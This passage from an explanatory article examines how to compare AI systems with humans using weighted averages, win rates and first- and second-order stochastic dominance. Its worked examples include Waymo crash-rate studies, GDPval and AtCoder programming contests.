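W's lead is 10 points when $w$ is a quarter. When condition 1 makes up half the cases, W and the humans both average 56.7, and when it makes up more than half, the humans are ahead.

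Condition 1 has the opposite effect on Y's result. Y is 55 points ahead of the humans in that condition and an average of 11.7 points behind in the other three, so the humans have the higher average when condition 1 makes up less than 17.5% of the cases. Z is ahead in all four conditions, so it leads under any weights.

Weighting all conditions equally is also a choice. Published averages over Atari games usually count every game equally, which is convenient but doesn't correspond to any real use. If the four conditions are patient groups, each hospital should weight them by its own mix of patients, so W may outperform the doctors at one hospital but not at another.

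### When the two sides get different cases

The formula applies the same weights to the AI and the humans. Records of real work often don't, because the two sides handled different cases. A hospital might give its AI mostly easy scans and keep the hard ones for its doctors, with results like these:

| | Score on easy cases | Score on hard cases | Share of easy cases | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
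| Humans | 90 | 50 | 20% | 58 |
| AI | 85 | 45 | 80% | 77 |

The AI's average is $0.8 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 45 = 77$, and the humans' is $0.2 \times 90 + 0.8 \times 50 = 58$. The AI leads by 19 points even though it is 5 points worse on both kinds of case. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Each average correctly describes one side's performance on its own cases, but the difference between them is a poor measure of skill.

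The evaluator can correct for this by comparing both sides on the same mix of cases. On the AI's mix, humans would average $0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 50 = 82$, which is 5 points more than the AI. The easier mix therefore raises the AI's average relative to the humans' by 24 points, and its weaker performance lowers it by 5, which leaves the raw lead of 19. Any shared mix would produce the same deficit here, because the AI is 5 points behind on both kinds of case. Usually the result depends on the mix, and the evaluator should use the one the AI will actually face.

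This correction requires a separate human score for each kind of case. It also removes only recorded differences. If the doctors' "hard" scans were harder than the AI's "hard" scans, the comparison would still be unfair to the doctors.

### Driverless cars

Driving suits the average criterion fairly well because crashes of similar severity can be added together, and a crash rate is already an average of the rates under different conditions, weighted by miles. But driverless taxis and ordinary drivers drive under very different mixes of conditions. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), people do 1.5% of their driving between midnight and 4 a.m., when crash rates are highest, and the company's driverless taxis do about four times that share.

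Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, which the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted, corrects for this. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, compared 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, with human driving in the counties that contain Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They took the human crashes and mileage from state records for 2023 and used traffic-volume data to divide the mileage by hour and day. This gave them a human crash rate $r_c$ for each combination $c$ of place and time. They then averaged these rates using Waymo's share of miles $w_c$ in each combination, so the human benchmark was

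$$B = \sum_c w_c\, r_c.$$

*Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024) introduced this kind of reweighting for driverless fleets. Its benchmark is the crash rate expected of average human drivers in the places and at the times that Waymo drives.

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with the benchmark | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployment | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
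| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

The matching raised the human benchmark to between 1.41 and 1.71 times the rate for all human driving in those counties. Waymo would still lead without the matching, though by less, because even at 1.71 its rate of injury crashes would be $0.18 \times 1.71$, or 31%, of the unmatched human rate. Night driving probably explains only part of the increase in the benchmark. If driving after midnight were four times as dangerous as average, raising its share from 1.5% to 6% would raise the overall rate by about 14%. The rest must come from other hours and from the busier streets where the taxis work.

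The company's own researchers did this study, but outsiders using another method also found a large reduction. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles. They judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash, because driverless-car companies had to report minor contacts that human drivers rarely report. Counting only the crashes that met this test, Waymo had 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same cities and years.

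Their pooled figure could in principle suffer from Simpson's paradox, because Waymo drove most of its miles in Phoenix, while the human miles had a different mix of cities. At the human crash rates they report for each city, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes in total, so the reduction with matched cities is about 67%, almost the same as the pooled figure. By city, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. Waymo had only two crashes in Austin, and with one fewer, its rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

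Teoh and colleagues couldn't match by time of day, or by neighborhood within a city. Neighborhood seems to matter most in San Francisco, where their human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's current published benchmark is 6.71. Waymo multiplies its benchmark by about 1.5 to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where it drives. Waymo's injury crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' comparison and is 90% below it in Waymo's own.

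Waymo's running figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. The human benchmark is matched to Waymo's driving by place but not by time of day. Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark overall, but the reduction varies a lot by crash type. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, where it predicts 169. The rear-end reduction may be smaller because drivers have much less control over being hit from behind. In data from Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

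Together these results show that if Waymo's cars replace average human drivers in the places and hours where they now operate, injury crashes should fall substantially. The results don't show how other companies' cars compare, or how Waymo's would do in heavy snow. Fatal crashes are so rare that researchers can't yet directly compare Waymo's rate with the human rate.

The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, as Teoh and colleagues point out, so a car can be safer than average and still be worse than a careful driver. As a hypothetical example, if a tenth of all miles produced half the crashes, drivers on the other nine tenths would crash at only 56% of the average rate. A car that was 30% safer than average would crash more often than those drivers, while one that was 82% safer would crash much less often. The real comparison is harder to make because nobody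 has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers.

Another complication is that a driverless car may have nobody in it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined a sample in which 28% of the driverless vehicles' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of the human drivers' crashes. For driverless vehicles with passengers, the share was 44%. Some of the reduction in injuries therefore comes from empty seats rather than better driving. That part still benefits public safety, but a passenger estimating the risk of a ride should discount it. Airbag deployments, which should depend less on how many people are in the car, also fell sharply.

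### Crash rates and the mix of crashes

A much-cited study seems to show that automated vehicles are worse than humans in two conditions. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched each of 548 California accidents involving highly automated vehicles with five accidents involving human drivers at similar places, days and times. They report odds ratios of 5.25 for dawn or dusk and 1.99 for turning, and in the abstract they describe accidents under these conditions as more frequent for automated vehicles.

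The study compares accidents with other accidents, however, and doesn't use mileage. An odds ratio of this kind shows which conditions make up a larger part of one side's accidents. Suppose that over the same miles human drivers have 10 crashes at dusk and 190 at other times, while automated cars have 5 and 19. The odds ratio for dusk is

$$\frac{5/19}{10/190} = 5,$$

although the automated cars have half as many crashes at dusk. They have just reduced their other crashes even more.

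The dusk figure is fragile for another reason. Before matching, dawn and dusk accounted for a smaller share of the automated vehicles' accidents (3.5%) than of the human drivers' (4.9%), the opposite of what the figure suggests, though the unmatched data also include cars with driver-assistance systems. Matching by time of day groups most dusk accidents with other dusk accidents. Only groups in which the light differed affect the estimate, and there may be few of them.

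The reversal does not appear where mileage is available. Scanlon and colleagues found lower rates of injury and airbag crashes for Waymo in every time window they examined, though a window can include both daylight and dusk. Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path were a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, less than half as large. Jang warns that the two studies define their cases too differently for a direct comparison. Abdel-Aty and Ding's results are a good reason to collect mileage for dusk and for turns, but they don't show that automated cars are more dangerous in those situations.

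### An average over every task

Miles provide natural weights for driving. A claim that AI is more intelligent than humans in general has no such source of weights, since nobody can say how often "tasks in general" come up. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal answer in 2007. They defined the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

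where the sum covers every computable environment $\mu$ that gives rewards within fixed limits, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect there. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. The agent with the highest possible average is the "Universal AI" that *From AGI to ASI*, of which Legg and Hutter are co-authors, places at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence.

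The definition applies the average criterion to all tasks at once, so its result depends on the weights, as it did for system W. The weights depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. If one task takes 10 bits and another 12 in some language, the first gets four times the weight of the second. A different language may have a built-in instruction that makes the second task shorter and reverses the ratio. An AI that leads by 20 points on the first task and trails by 20 on the second would then outperform humans with one language's weights and underperform them with the other's. With infinitely many tasks, the same problem remains unless one side is at least as good at all of them. Nobody can compute $K$ in general, so the formula is useful for theory but can't provide a score for a person or a model.

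### How often the AI wins

Many evaluations report a win rate instead of a mean. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the AI's result is better than a human's, regardless of the margin. An AI that beats a human by 1 point on each of nine tasks and loses by 30 on the tenth has a win rate of 90%, but its mean score is 2.1 points lower than the human's.

Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, uses the win rate as one of three checks on a lead in the mean. The second check divides the mean lead by the standard deviation of the leads across tasks. The third, the breakdown point, is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would cancel the lead. The four invented systems give these results:

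| System | Mean lead | Conditions won | Mean lead divided by standard deviation | Conditions to remove to cancel the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 3 of 4 | 0.47 | 2 |
| X | 8.75 | 3 of 4 | 0.53 | 2 |
| Y | 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Z | 2.5 | 4 of 4 | 1.44 | None would |

Z has the smallest mean lead but the most consistent one. Y wins only half the conditions, and without condition 1 it would be behind. Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards that rank AI models by their means, and in more than half of the comparisons between leading models, the winner failed at least one check. The checks are lenient, since they only require a win rate above 60%. On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, failures were most common among the top ten models, whose means are close. Using more subjects didn't reduce the failures, so they seem to come from real differences between subjects.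 Oh compared models with each other, but an AI's lead over humans can be just as uneven.

Win rates have a stranger problem, which is that they may not produce a ranking at all. Imagine three dice, each with three numbers that appear on two faces:

- Die A has 2, 4 and 9.
- Die B has 1, 6 and 8.
- Die C has 3, 5 and 7.

When A and B are rolled together, there are nine equally likely pairs of numbers. A wins with a 9 against anything and with a 2 or a 4 against a 1, which makes five pairs out of nine. B also beats C in five pairs out of nine, and C beats A in five out of nine. Each die usually loses to one of the others, so none is best. All three have a mean of 5. Replacing A's 9s with 12s would raise its mean to 6 without changing which rolls win. A would then have the highest mean but would still usually lose to C.

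The same can happen with an AI, a group of experts and an older AI. Even if the new AI usually beats the old one, and the old one usually beats the experts, the experts may usually beat the new AI. Mean scores can't form such a cycle if all three are scored on the same tasks with the same weights.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval is probably the best-known test that compares AI with professionals by win rate. According to Epoch AI, it has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Each task is to produce a piece of real work, such as a spreadsheet, a presentation or a legal document. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks and produced the human responses. An expert in the field then reads the task and two unlabeled responses, one from a model and one from a professional, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

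The first results came out in September 2025 and covered 220 of the tasks. Axios reported in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) that the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, was as good as or better than the professional 47.6% of the time. Margondai, Rader and colleagues point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that the professionals therefore still won most comparisons, and that the graders agreed with each other only to a limited extent. In OpenAI's later update, several models passed 50% and the best reached roughly 74%.

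These percentages count ties as wins for the model, so a score of 50% doesn't mean the two sides are equal. If a fifth of comparisons were ties and the two sides split the rest evenly, the model would score 60%. At 74%, professionals win 26% of comparisons, and the model wins more often than they do as long as ties make up less than 48%. Epoch AI therefore shows the win rate without ties as its main figure and offers the combined figure as an alternative.

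A win rate of this kind supports the claim that experts usually like the model's work at least as much as the professional's. It doesn't show that a company would gain by using the model, because a slightly clearer slide counts as much as a disastrous error in a contract. If the model's work were worth $100 more than the professional's in 74% of cases and $1,000 less in the other 26%, the company would lose an average of $186 per task. The real amounts are unknown and could equally favor the model, especially since it works much faster and costs less, though Margondai and colleagues note that OpenAI's speed and cost estimates leave out the time people spend checking the results.

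Newer models have mostly been compared with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks models on GDPval tasks by Elo rating and puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866. It fixes the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 266 points means Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of its comparisons with DeepSeek's model. The leaderboard's scale has no human reference point, and a win rate between DeepSeek's model and professionals wouldn't be enough to supply one, because we can't infer how often A beats C from how often A beats B and B beats C. Elo ratings can't reveal this problem, since they would give the three dice equal ratings and predict that each wins half its rolls against each of the others.

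## Better odds at every score level (first-order stochastic dominance)

The mean and the win rate can rank the same results differently because the mean takes the size of each margin into account and the win rate doesn't. First-order stochastic dominance avoids having to choose between them. It requires that, at any given score level, the AI be at least as likely as humans to reach that level, and that it be more likely to do so for at least one level.

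Let $F_A$ and $F_H$ be the cumulative distribution functions of the AI's and the humans' scores. The AI dominates if

$$F_A(x) \le F_H(x) \ \text{ for every } x, \qquad F_A(x) < F_H(x) \ \text{ for some } x.$$

The lower curve is better, so the AI's curve must never rise above the humans' curve and must lie below it somewhere. If the curves cross, neither side dominates the other.

We can also state this criterion in terms of quantiles. If $Q(p)$ is the quantile for share $p$, the AI's quantile $Q_A(p)$ must be at least as high as the human quantile $Q_H(p)$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1, and higher over some range of $p$. With four equally weighted conditions, we can check this by sorting each side's scores and comparing lowest with lowest, second-lowest with second-lowest, and so on.

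| | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest | Dominates humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 40 | 60 | 70 | 90 | |
| System W | 20 | 85 | 95 | 100 | No, behind at the bottom |
| System X | 70 | 70 | 75 | 80 | No, behind at the top |
| System Y | 45 | 65 | 75 | 95 | Yes |
| System Z | 45 | 62 | 72 | 91 | Yes |

Y is 5 points ahead of the humans at every position, even though it trails them by 15 points in condition 2 and by 25 in condition 4. W and X have the highest means of the four systems, but neither dominates the humans. Z is the only system that beats the humans in every condition, yet Y dominates Z because it ties at the lowest position and leads at the other three.

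### Why people who value scores differently must agree

Suppose someone values a score of $x$ at $u(x)$, where $u$ rises with $x$. One person might value every point equally, while another might care mostly about avoiding very low scores. If the AI dominates, its results have a higher expected value for both, and for everyone else who prefers higher scores.

To see why, let the possible scores be $x_0 < x_1 < \dots < x_n$, and think of $u$ as a staircase. Step $k$ is worth $u(x_k) - u(x_{k-1})$, and a side collects it whenever it scores at least $x_k$. The difference in expected value is then

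$$E[u(A)] - E[u(H)] = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(u(x_k) - u(x_{k-1})\big)\big(P(A \ge x_k) - P(H \ge x_k)\big),$$

where $A$ and $H$ are the AI's and the humans' scores. The first factor in each term is positive because $u$ rises. If the AI dominates, the second factor is never negative and is positive at least once, so the whole sum is positive.

Conversely, if humans are more likely than the AI to reach some level, a person who puts nearly all the value on reaching that level will prefer the humans. X leads the humans by 8.75 points on average but never reaches 90, whereas the humans reach it in a quarter of the conditions. Someone who adds a bonus of more than 35 points for reaching 90 will prefer the humans, because a quarter of 35 is 8.75. W leads by 10 points on average but scores below 40 in a quarter of the conditions, so a penalty of more than 40 points for such a score reverses its lead.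 No bonus or penalty of this kind can put the humans ahead of Y.

Economists wanted a result like this because an adviser rarely knows exactly how a client values money. If the client prefers more money to less, the adviser can discard any investment that another one dominates. James Quirk and Rubin Saposnik brought this criterion into economics in *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions* (1962). *Rules for Ordering Uncertain Prospects* (1969), by Josef Hadar and William Russell, and *The Efficiency Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1969), by Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy, developed the theory further and also treated second-order dominance, for clients who dislike risk. Statisticians already knew the first-order criterion, which Erich Lehmann had studied in 1955.

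The criterion suits AI tests even better than investments in one respect. Money has a natural unit, but most test scores don't, and nobody knows whether going from 40 to 50 on a benchmark is as big an improvement as going from 80 to 90. If one side dominates, it still dominates after the scores are converted to another scale that keeps their order, even though the conversion can change which side has the higher mean.

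Dominance also can't produce a cycle like the one among the three dice. If one curve lies below a second and the second lies below a third, the first lies below the third. None of the dice dominates another, because their curves cross.

### What sorting leaves out

Sorting the scores removes the record of which condition each one came from. This does no harm when one person or company bears all the results and values a given score equally in every condition. For example, if the four conditions are kinds of programming problem and a solution scoring 95 is equally useful on any of them, the company needs only the sorted scores.

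If the conditions are patient groups, the company's reasoning fails. Patients in group 4 would get care that scores 65 instead of 90, and the large improvement in group 1 would not help them. The sorted scores also don't show the best way to use Y. A hospital that used Y for groups 1 and 3 and kept its doctors for groups 2 and 4 would get scores of 95, 75, 60 and 90, for a mean of 80, compared with 70 for Y alone and 65 for the doctors alone.

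Y's result also depends heavily on the weights, despite its 5-point lead. Y reaches 90 only in condition 1, and the humans reach it only in condition 4, so Y can dominate only if condition 1 is at least as common as condition 4. Y falls short of 60 only in condition 2, and the humans only in condition 1, so condition 1 must also be at least as common as condition 2. Equal weights meet both requirements with no margin. If condition 1 made up 24% of cases, condition 4 made up 26% and the others 25% each, Y would no longer dominate, although its mean would still be about 4 points higher. Z would dominate under any positive weights.

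### One system against a population of people

So far the distributions have been across conditions. Many studies instead have one AI score and a distribution of scores across people. In those studies, first-order dominance is an extremely demanding standard.

A system that scores $c$ every time dominates a group of people only if it does at least as well as the best of them. If even one person scores above $c$, the humans have some chance of reaching that person's score and the system has none. If nobody scores above $c$ and at least one person scores below it, the system dominates. By the same reasoning, the group dominates the system only if $c$ is no higher than the worst person's score. If $c$ is strictly between the worst and best scores, the two are incomparable.

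Some very strong results fall in the range in between. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), an OpenAI system placed sixth at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming competition for school students. It finished ahead of 98% of the 330 human participants, but it was still incomparable with them as a group because five of them did better.

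A year later, an AI did pass. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a specialized version of the language model Nemotron-3-Ultra scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 problems, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. The best human scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12. Because 535.4 is higher than the best human score, it dominates the contestants' scores, whatever the rest of them were. The result is from one run, though, and another run might score lower.

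A system whose scores vary between runs can dominate human readers even when a steadier system with a higher mean does not. The five readers from earlier scored 50, 60, 60, 80 and 100. A system that always scores 95 doesn't dominate them, because one reader got 100. A second system that scores 55, 65, 65, 85 and 100 equally often does dominate them, although its mean is only 74 and it would score lower than the steady system in four runs out of five. The steady system fails only because someone who cares only about a perfect score would prefer a randomly chosen reader. Few employers have such preferences, and second-order dominance excludes them.

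The number of people tested also matters, because a system can dominate a small group but no longer dominate once researchers recruit more people. If a system's score hardly varies, saying that it "dominates the participants" means little more than that it beat the best participant, which is the clearer way to say it. Comparing the score distributions of an AI and a typical expert across tasks is a more informative way to find out whether the AI is better than the expert.

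### ALE-Bench and what a rating can conceal

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie et al., 2025) makes such a comparison across programming contests. The benchmark contains 40 problems from heuristic contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder, whose contests typically attract about 1,000 people each. In one problem, a program has to choose 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and plan a short route to serve them. Nobody knows the best possible answers to these problems, so contestants keep improving their programs until time runs out.

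AtCoder converts a contestant's rank in each contest into a number called performance, which usually lies between 0 and 3500 and makes different contests comparable. It also combines each person's performances into a rating. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a small reasoning model from April 2025, revised its programs for up to four hours per problem and earned a rating of 2104. That put it in the top 11.8% of active users. Imajuku and colleagues then compared its performances with those of 56 people rated between 2050 and 2150:

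| Performance of at least | o4-mini-high, share of problems | People with similar ratings, average share of contests |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100% | 98.8% |
| 1600 | 32.5% | 56.2% |
| 2000 | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| 2400 | 5.0% | 4.0% |

The curves cross twice, so neither side dominates. The model was slightly more likely than these people to avoid a very poor result and slightly more likely to get an outstanding one, but much less likely to get a good one. It got an outstanding result on only two of the 40 problems (5.0%), and with one fewer it would have been behind at that level too. Each figure for the model comes from a single run.

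The rating hid the weak middle of this distribution because AtCoder designed its ratings to encourage people to take risks. A few excellent results can raise a rating a lot, while poor ones barely lower it. The model also had more chances at excellent results because it attempted all 40 problems, while people in this group had entered about 27 contests on average. The model's mean performance of 1520 was below the group's 1653 and would place it only in the top 22.3% of users. For these reasons, Imajuku and colleagues recommend judging AI systems by their mean performance and performance distribution.

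In their data for other ratings, the model led at all four levels only against groups rated up to about 1600, roughly 500 points below its own rating. This is strong evidence that it dominates those groups, but not quite proof, because four levels aren't a complete curve.

Most of the model's deficit comes from long contests, which last between one and two weeks. They supply 17 of the 40 problems, and the other 23 come from short contests, which usually last four hours. The model reached 1600 on 12 of the 23 problems from short contests (52%) but on only one of the 17 from long contests. On the short-contest problems, it would also have been ahead of the similarly rated people at 2000, by 26% to 22.5%, and only one problem short of them at 1600. This comparison is approximate because the published human figures combine both types of contest.

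Imajuku and colleagues suggest that the model does better in short contests because it can write over 100 programs in four hours, far more than a person can. All six of its performances above 2000 came on short-contest problems that suit simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. But the model also had only four hours on the long-contest problems, while the people had a week or more. The results therefore don't show how it would have done in long contests with equal time.

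One advantage of first-order dominance is that it uses only the two sides' score distributions, so they don't have to face the same problems. The model can be compared with people who each entered a different set of contests. But people who enter only the contests that suit them will look stronger than they are.

### Newer systems

Imajuku and colleagues also built ALE-Agent, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write about 1,000 programs per problem. They tested it on ten of the 40 problems. It reached 400 on all of them, 1600 on 70%, 2000 on 30% and 2400 on 20%, so it led at all four levels against the group that o4-mini-high had failed to dominate. But ALE-Agent's rating was 2222, higher than that group's, and people rated between 2200 and 2300 reached 2000 slightly more often than it did, in 36.5% of contests. With only ten problems, one more success at 2000 would have put ALE-Agent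 ahead of them at that level.

Later systems improved on ALE-Agent on the same ten problems. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports a performance of at least 1600 on 80% of them. *EvoX* (2026), which started from ALE-Agent, reports a mean of 1958, compared with ALE-Agent's 1875. A higher mean satisfies the average criterion but doesn't show whether the weak results have improved.

Results on a single problem show even less about the distribution. On ahc039, a problem where a program must draw a polygon that meets certain constraints, ALE-Agent's performance was 2880, enough for fifth place in the original contest. Starting from that solution, the system in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reached first place. Coding agents in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) also beat the best human solution. So AI can outdo every contestant on ahc039, but ALE-Agent's performance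 on the other nine problems ranged from 1189 to 2446, and *KAPSO* (2026) notes that the agent's success on ahc039 didn't carry over consistently to similar short contests.

Live contests also show the difference between winning once and having a better distribution of results. Sakana AI, the company behind ALE-Agent, reports that a newer version of the agent won an AtCoder contest in December 2025 against 804 people. It was the agent's first win, and its rating over all its contests was 2592, which corresponds to 66th place among active users, so its overall record was still below that of the best people.

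By July 2026, the best systems performed much better than this. At that month's AtCoder World Tour Finals, an OpenAI system beat all the human finalists in the heuristic division, where it had come second a year earlier. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the organizers had chosen a problem designed to help humans. The 2025 champion, Przemysław Dębiak, guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score.

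The system also won the algorithm division, where problems have exact solutions. It scored 8,300 points to the best human's 4,300, as The Decoder reports, and solved two problems that no finalist could. It outscored every finalist in both divisions, so it dominated them. Two contests are too few to show how often it would do badly. Still, a system that beats the world's best programmers by such margins would probably also dominate people with ratings like o4-mini-high's across ALE-Bench's short contests.

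## Higher and steadier scores (second-order stochastic dominance)

Second-order stochastic dominance requires agreement only among people who want higher scores and dislike variation, so it excludes a gambler who would choose a reader with a one-in-five chance of scoring 100 over a system that always scores 95. This also helps system X in the invented table, because X fails first-order dominance only by never reaching 90.

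The definition uses the area under the cumulative distribution function. The AI dominates in the second-order sense if

$$\int_{-\infty}^{t} F_A(x)\,dx \;\le\; \int_{-\infty}^{t} F_H(x)\,dx \ \text{ for every } t,$$

with a smaller area for at least one $t$. The AI's curve may now rise above the humans' curve, as long as the AI has built up a large enough lead at lower scores. X's curve is above the humans' only between 80 and 90, where it is higher by a quarter, which costs X 2.5 units of area. Up to a score of 80, the area is 17.5 for the humans and 6.25 for X. X therefore has a lead of 11.25 to draw on and still has 8.75 left at 90, which is also its lead in the mean.

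Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, interpret the area as the average amount by which results miss a target $t$, where a result above the target counts as a miss of zero. With a target of 80, the humans miss by 40, 20, 10 and 0, which averages 17.5. The AI dominates if its average miss is no larger than the humans' for every target and smaller for at least one.

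### Adding up the scores from the bottom

With equally weighted conditions, there is no need to calculate areas. It is enough to sort each side's scores and add them up from the lowest:

| | Lowest | Lowest two | Lowest three | All four | Dominates humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 40 | 100 | 170 | 260 | |
| System W | 20 | 105 | 200 | 300 | No, behind at the first step |
| System X | 70 | 140 | 215 | 295 | Yes |
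| System Y | 45 | 110 | 185 | 280 | Yes |
| System Z | 45 | 107 | 179 | 270 | Yes |

W fails the test because of its score of 20 in condition 1, even though it has the highest mean of the four systems and outscores the humans in three of the four columns. Y and Z pass because they dominate the humans in the first-order sense, which implies second-order dominance.

Dividing each sum by the number of scores in it gives the expected shortfall, which is the mean of the worst share of results. For the worst half, it is 50 for the humans, 52.5 for W and 70 for X. In general, for the worst share $p$,

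$$ES(p) = \frac{1}{p}\int_0^p Q(s)\,ds,$$

where $Q$ is the quantile function. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove that comparing areas at every target is equivalent to comparing these means at every share.

The terminology is inconsistent. *Integrated quantile functions* (Gushchin and Borzykh, 2017) lists "Conditional Value at Risk", "Average Value at Risk" and "expected tail loss" as other names for expected shortfall. But Ogryczak and Ruszczyński use "expected shortfall" for the average amount by which a value falls below a target. Insurers often measure losses, for which high numbers are bad, so their expected shortfall averages the highest values.

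The criterion can also compare the AI systems with each other. X dominates both Y and Z, even though Y and Z dominate the humans in the first-order sense and X does not. X and W are incomparable, because X is ahead in the first three columns and W is ahead in the last. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Beyond Expectations* when they tried to train models using stochastic dominance. Since there may be no model that dominates all the others, they search for one that no other model dominates. W and X both meet that standard here, so someone choosing between them still has to decide how much a very low score matters.

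### Who has to agree

Second-order dominance considers people whose valuations are increasing and concave, which means that an extra point never does harm and is never worth more than the point before it. The simplest example is a person who counts every point up to some cap and ignores the rest. With a cap of 70, the human scores count as 40, 60, 70 and 70, for an average of 60, while X averages 70. With a cap of 40, the humans average 40 and W averages 35.

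A result's capped value is the cap minus the amount by which the result misses it. The AI therefore has the smaller average miss at every target exactly when it has the higher average value under every cap. Every other concave valuation is a mixture of capped ones. Let $x_0 < x_1 < \dots < x_n$ be the possible scores, let $s_k$ be the value of a point between $x_{k-1}$ and $x_k$, and set $s_{n+1} = 0$. Then

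$$E[u(A)] - E[u(H)] = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (s_k - s_{k+1})\big(E[\min(A, x_k)] - E[\min(H, x_k)]\big).$$

The first factor is never negative, because later points are worth no more than earlier ones. If the AI dominates, the second factor is never negative either. Nobody with such a valuation then prefers the humans, and anyone who values each point strictly less than the one before prefers the AI. *Stochastic dominance of sums of risks under dependence conditions* (2025) states the equivalence for general distributions.

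The group includes people who value every point equally, so a dominating system's mean score must be at least as high as the humans'.

Unlike first-order dominance, second-order dominance depends on the scale. Suppose the test's designers change a score of 90 to 150 and leave the lower scores alone. The scores keep their order, but the humans now total 320 while X still totals 295, so X no longer dominates. A claim of second-order dominance therefore needs a scale on which the size of a gap is meaningful, such as the share of patients diagnosed correctly. Conversions that shrink the gaps between high scores relative to those between low scores preserve dominance, since they only make the valuation more concave.

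### What counts as more variation

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, asked when one uncertain quantity is more variable than another with the same mean. They considered four possible answers:

- It is the other quantity plus noise that averages zero whatever the other quantity's value.
- Everyone who dislikes risk prefers the other.
- It has more weight in its tails.
- It has a higher variance.

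They proved that the first three are equivalent and that the fourth is different.

The third answer is based on the mean-preserving spread, which moves some results down and others up, away from each other, without changing the mean. If one of X's scores of 70 falls to 60 and its 80 rises to 90, its scores become 60, 70, 75 and 90, with the same total of 295. If the lowest three then fall to 40, 60 and 70, the scores match the humans' exactly. A person who wants higher scores and dislikes variation objects to both changes, and so prefers X to the humans. Spreads and reductions cannot turn W's scores into the humans', because neither can raise the lowest score from W's 20 to the humans' 40.

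Such a route exists whenever one side dominates. In *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, a comment on Rothschild and Stiglitz's original paper, Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) corrected an error in the construction of the spreads and found that all the original conclusions still held. In *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, Abe (2024) gives a simpler construction for two distributions with equal means.

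Unlike the other answers, the variance can rank pairs about which people who dislike risk disagree. Scores of 30, 70, 70 and 70 have a mean of 60 and a variance of 300. Scores of 40, 40, 80 and 80 have the same mean and a variance of 400. The first set has the lower variance, but someone who mainly fears scores below 40 will choose the second. A mean and a standard deviation for each side are therefore usually not enough to establish second-order dominance. If both distributions are normal, however, one side dominates when its mean is at least as high and its variance is no larger.

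Guan, Huang and Wang (2024), in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance*, prove a result about insurance and investment that is also useful for judging software updates. If the average effect of a change on the worst original results is zero or negative, however many of those results are counted, the change benefits no one who dislikes risk. Suppose a system scores 50, 60, 70 and 80 in four conditions, and an update changes these scores by −5, +3, −2 and +4. Starting from the lowest score, the running totals of the changes are −5, −2, −4 and 0. None of these is positive, so the old version dominates the new one, even though the mean is unchanged and two conditions improved.

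### Systems that always get the same score

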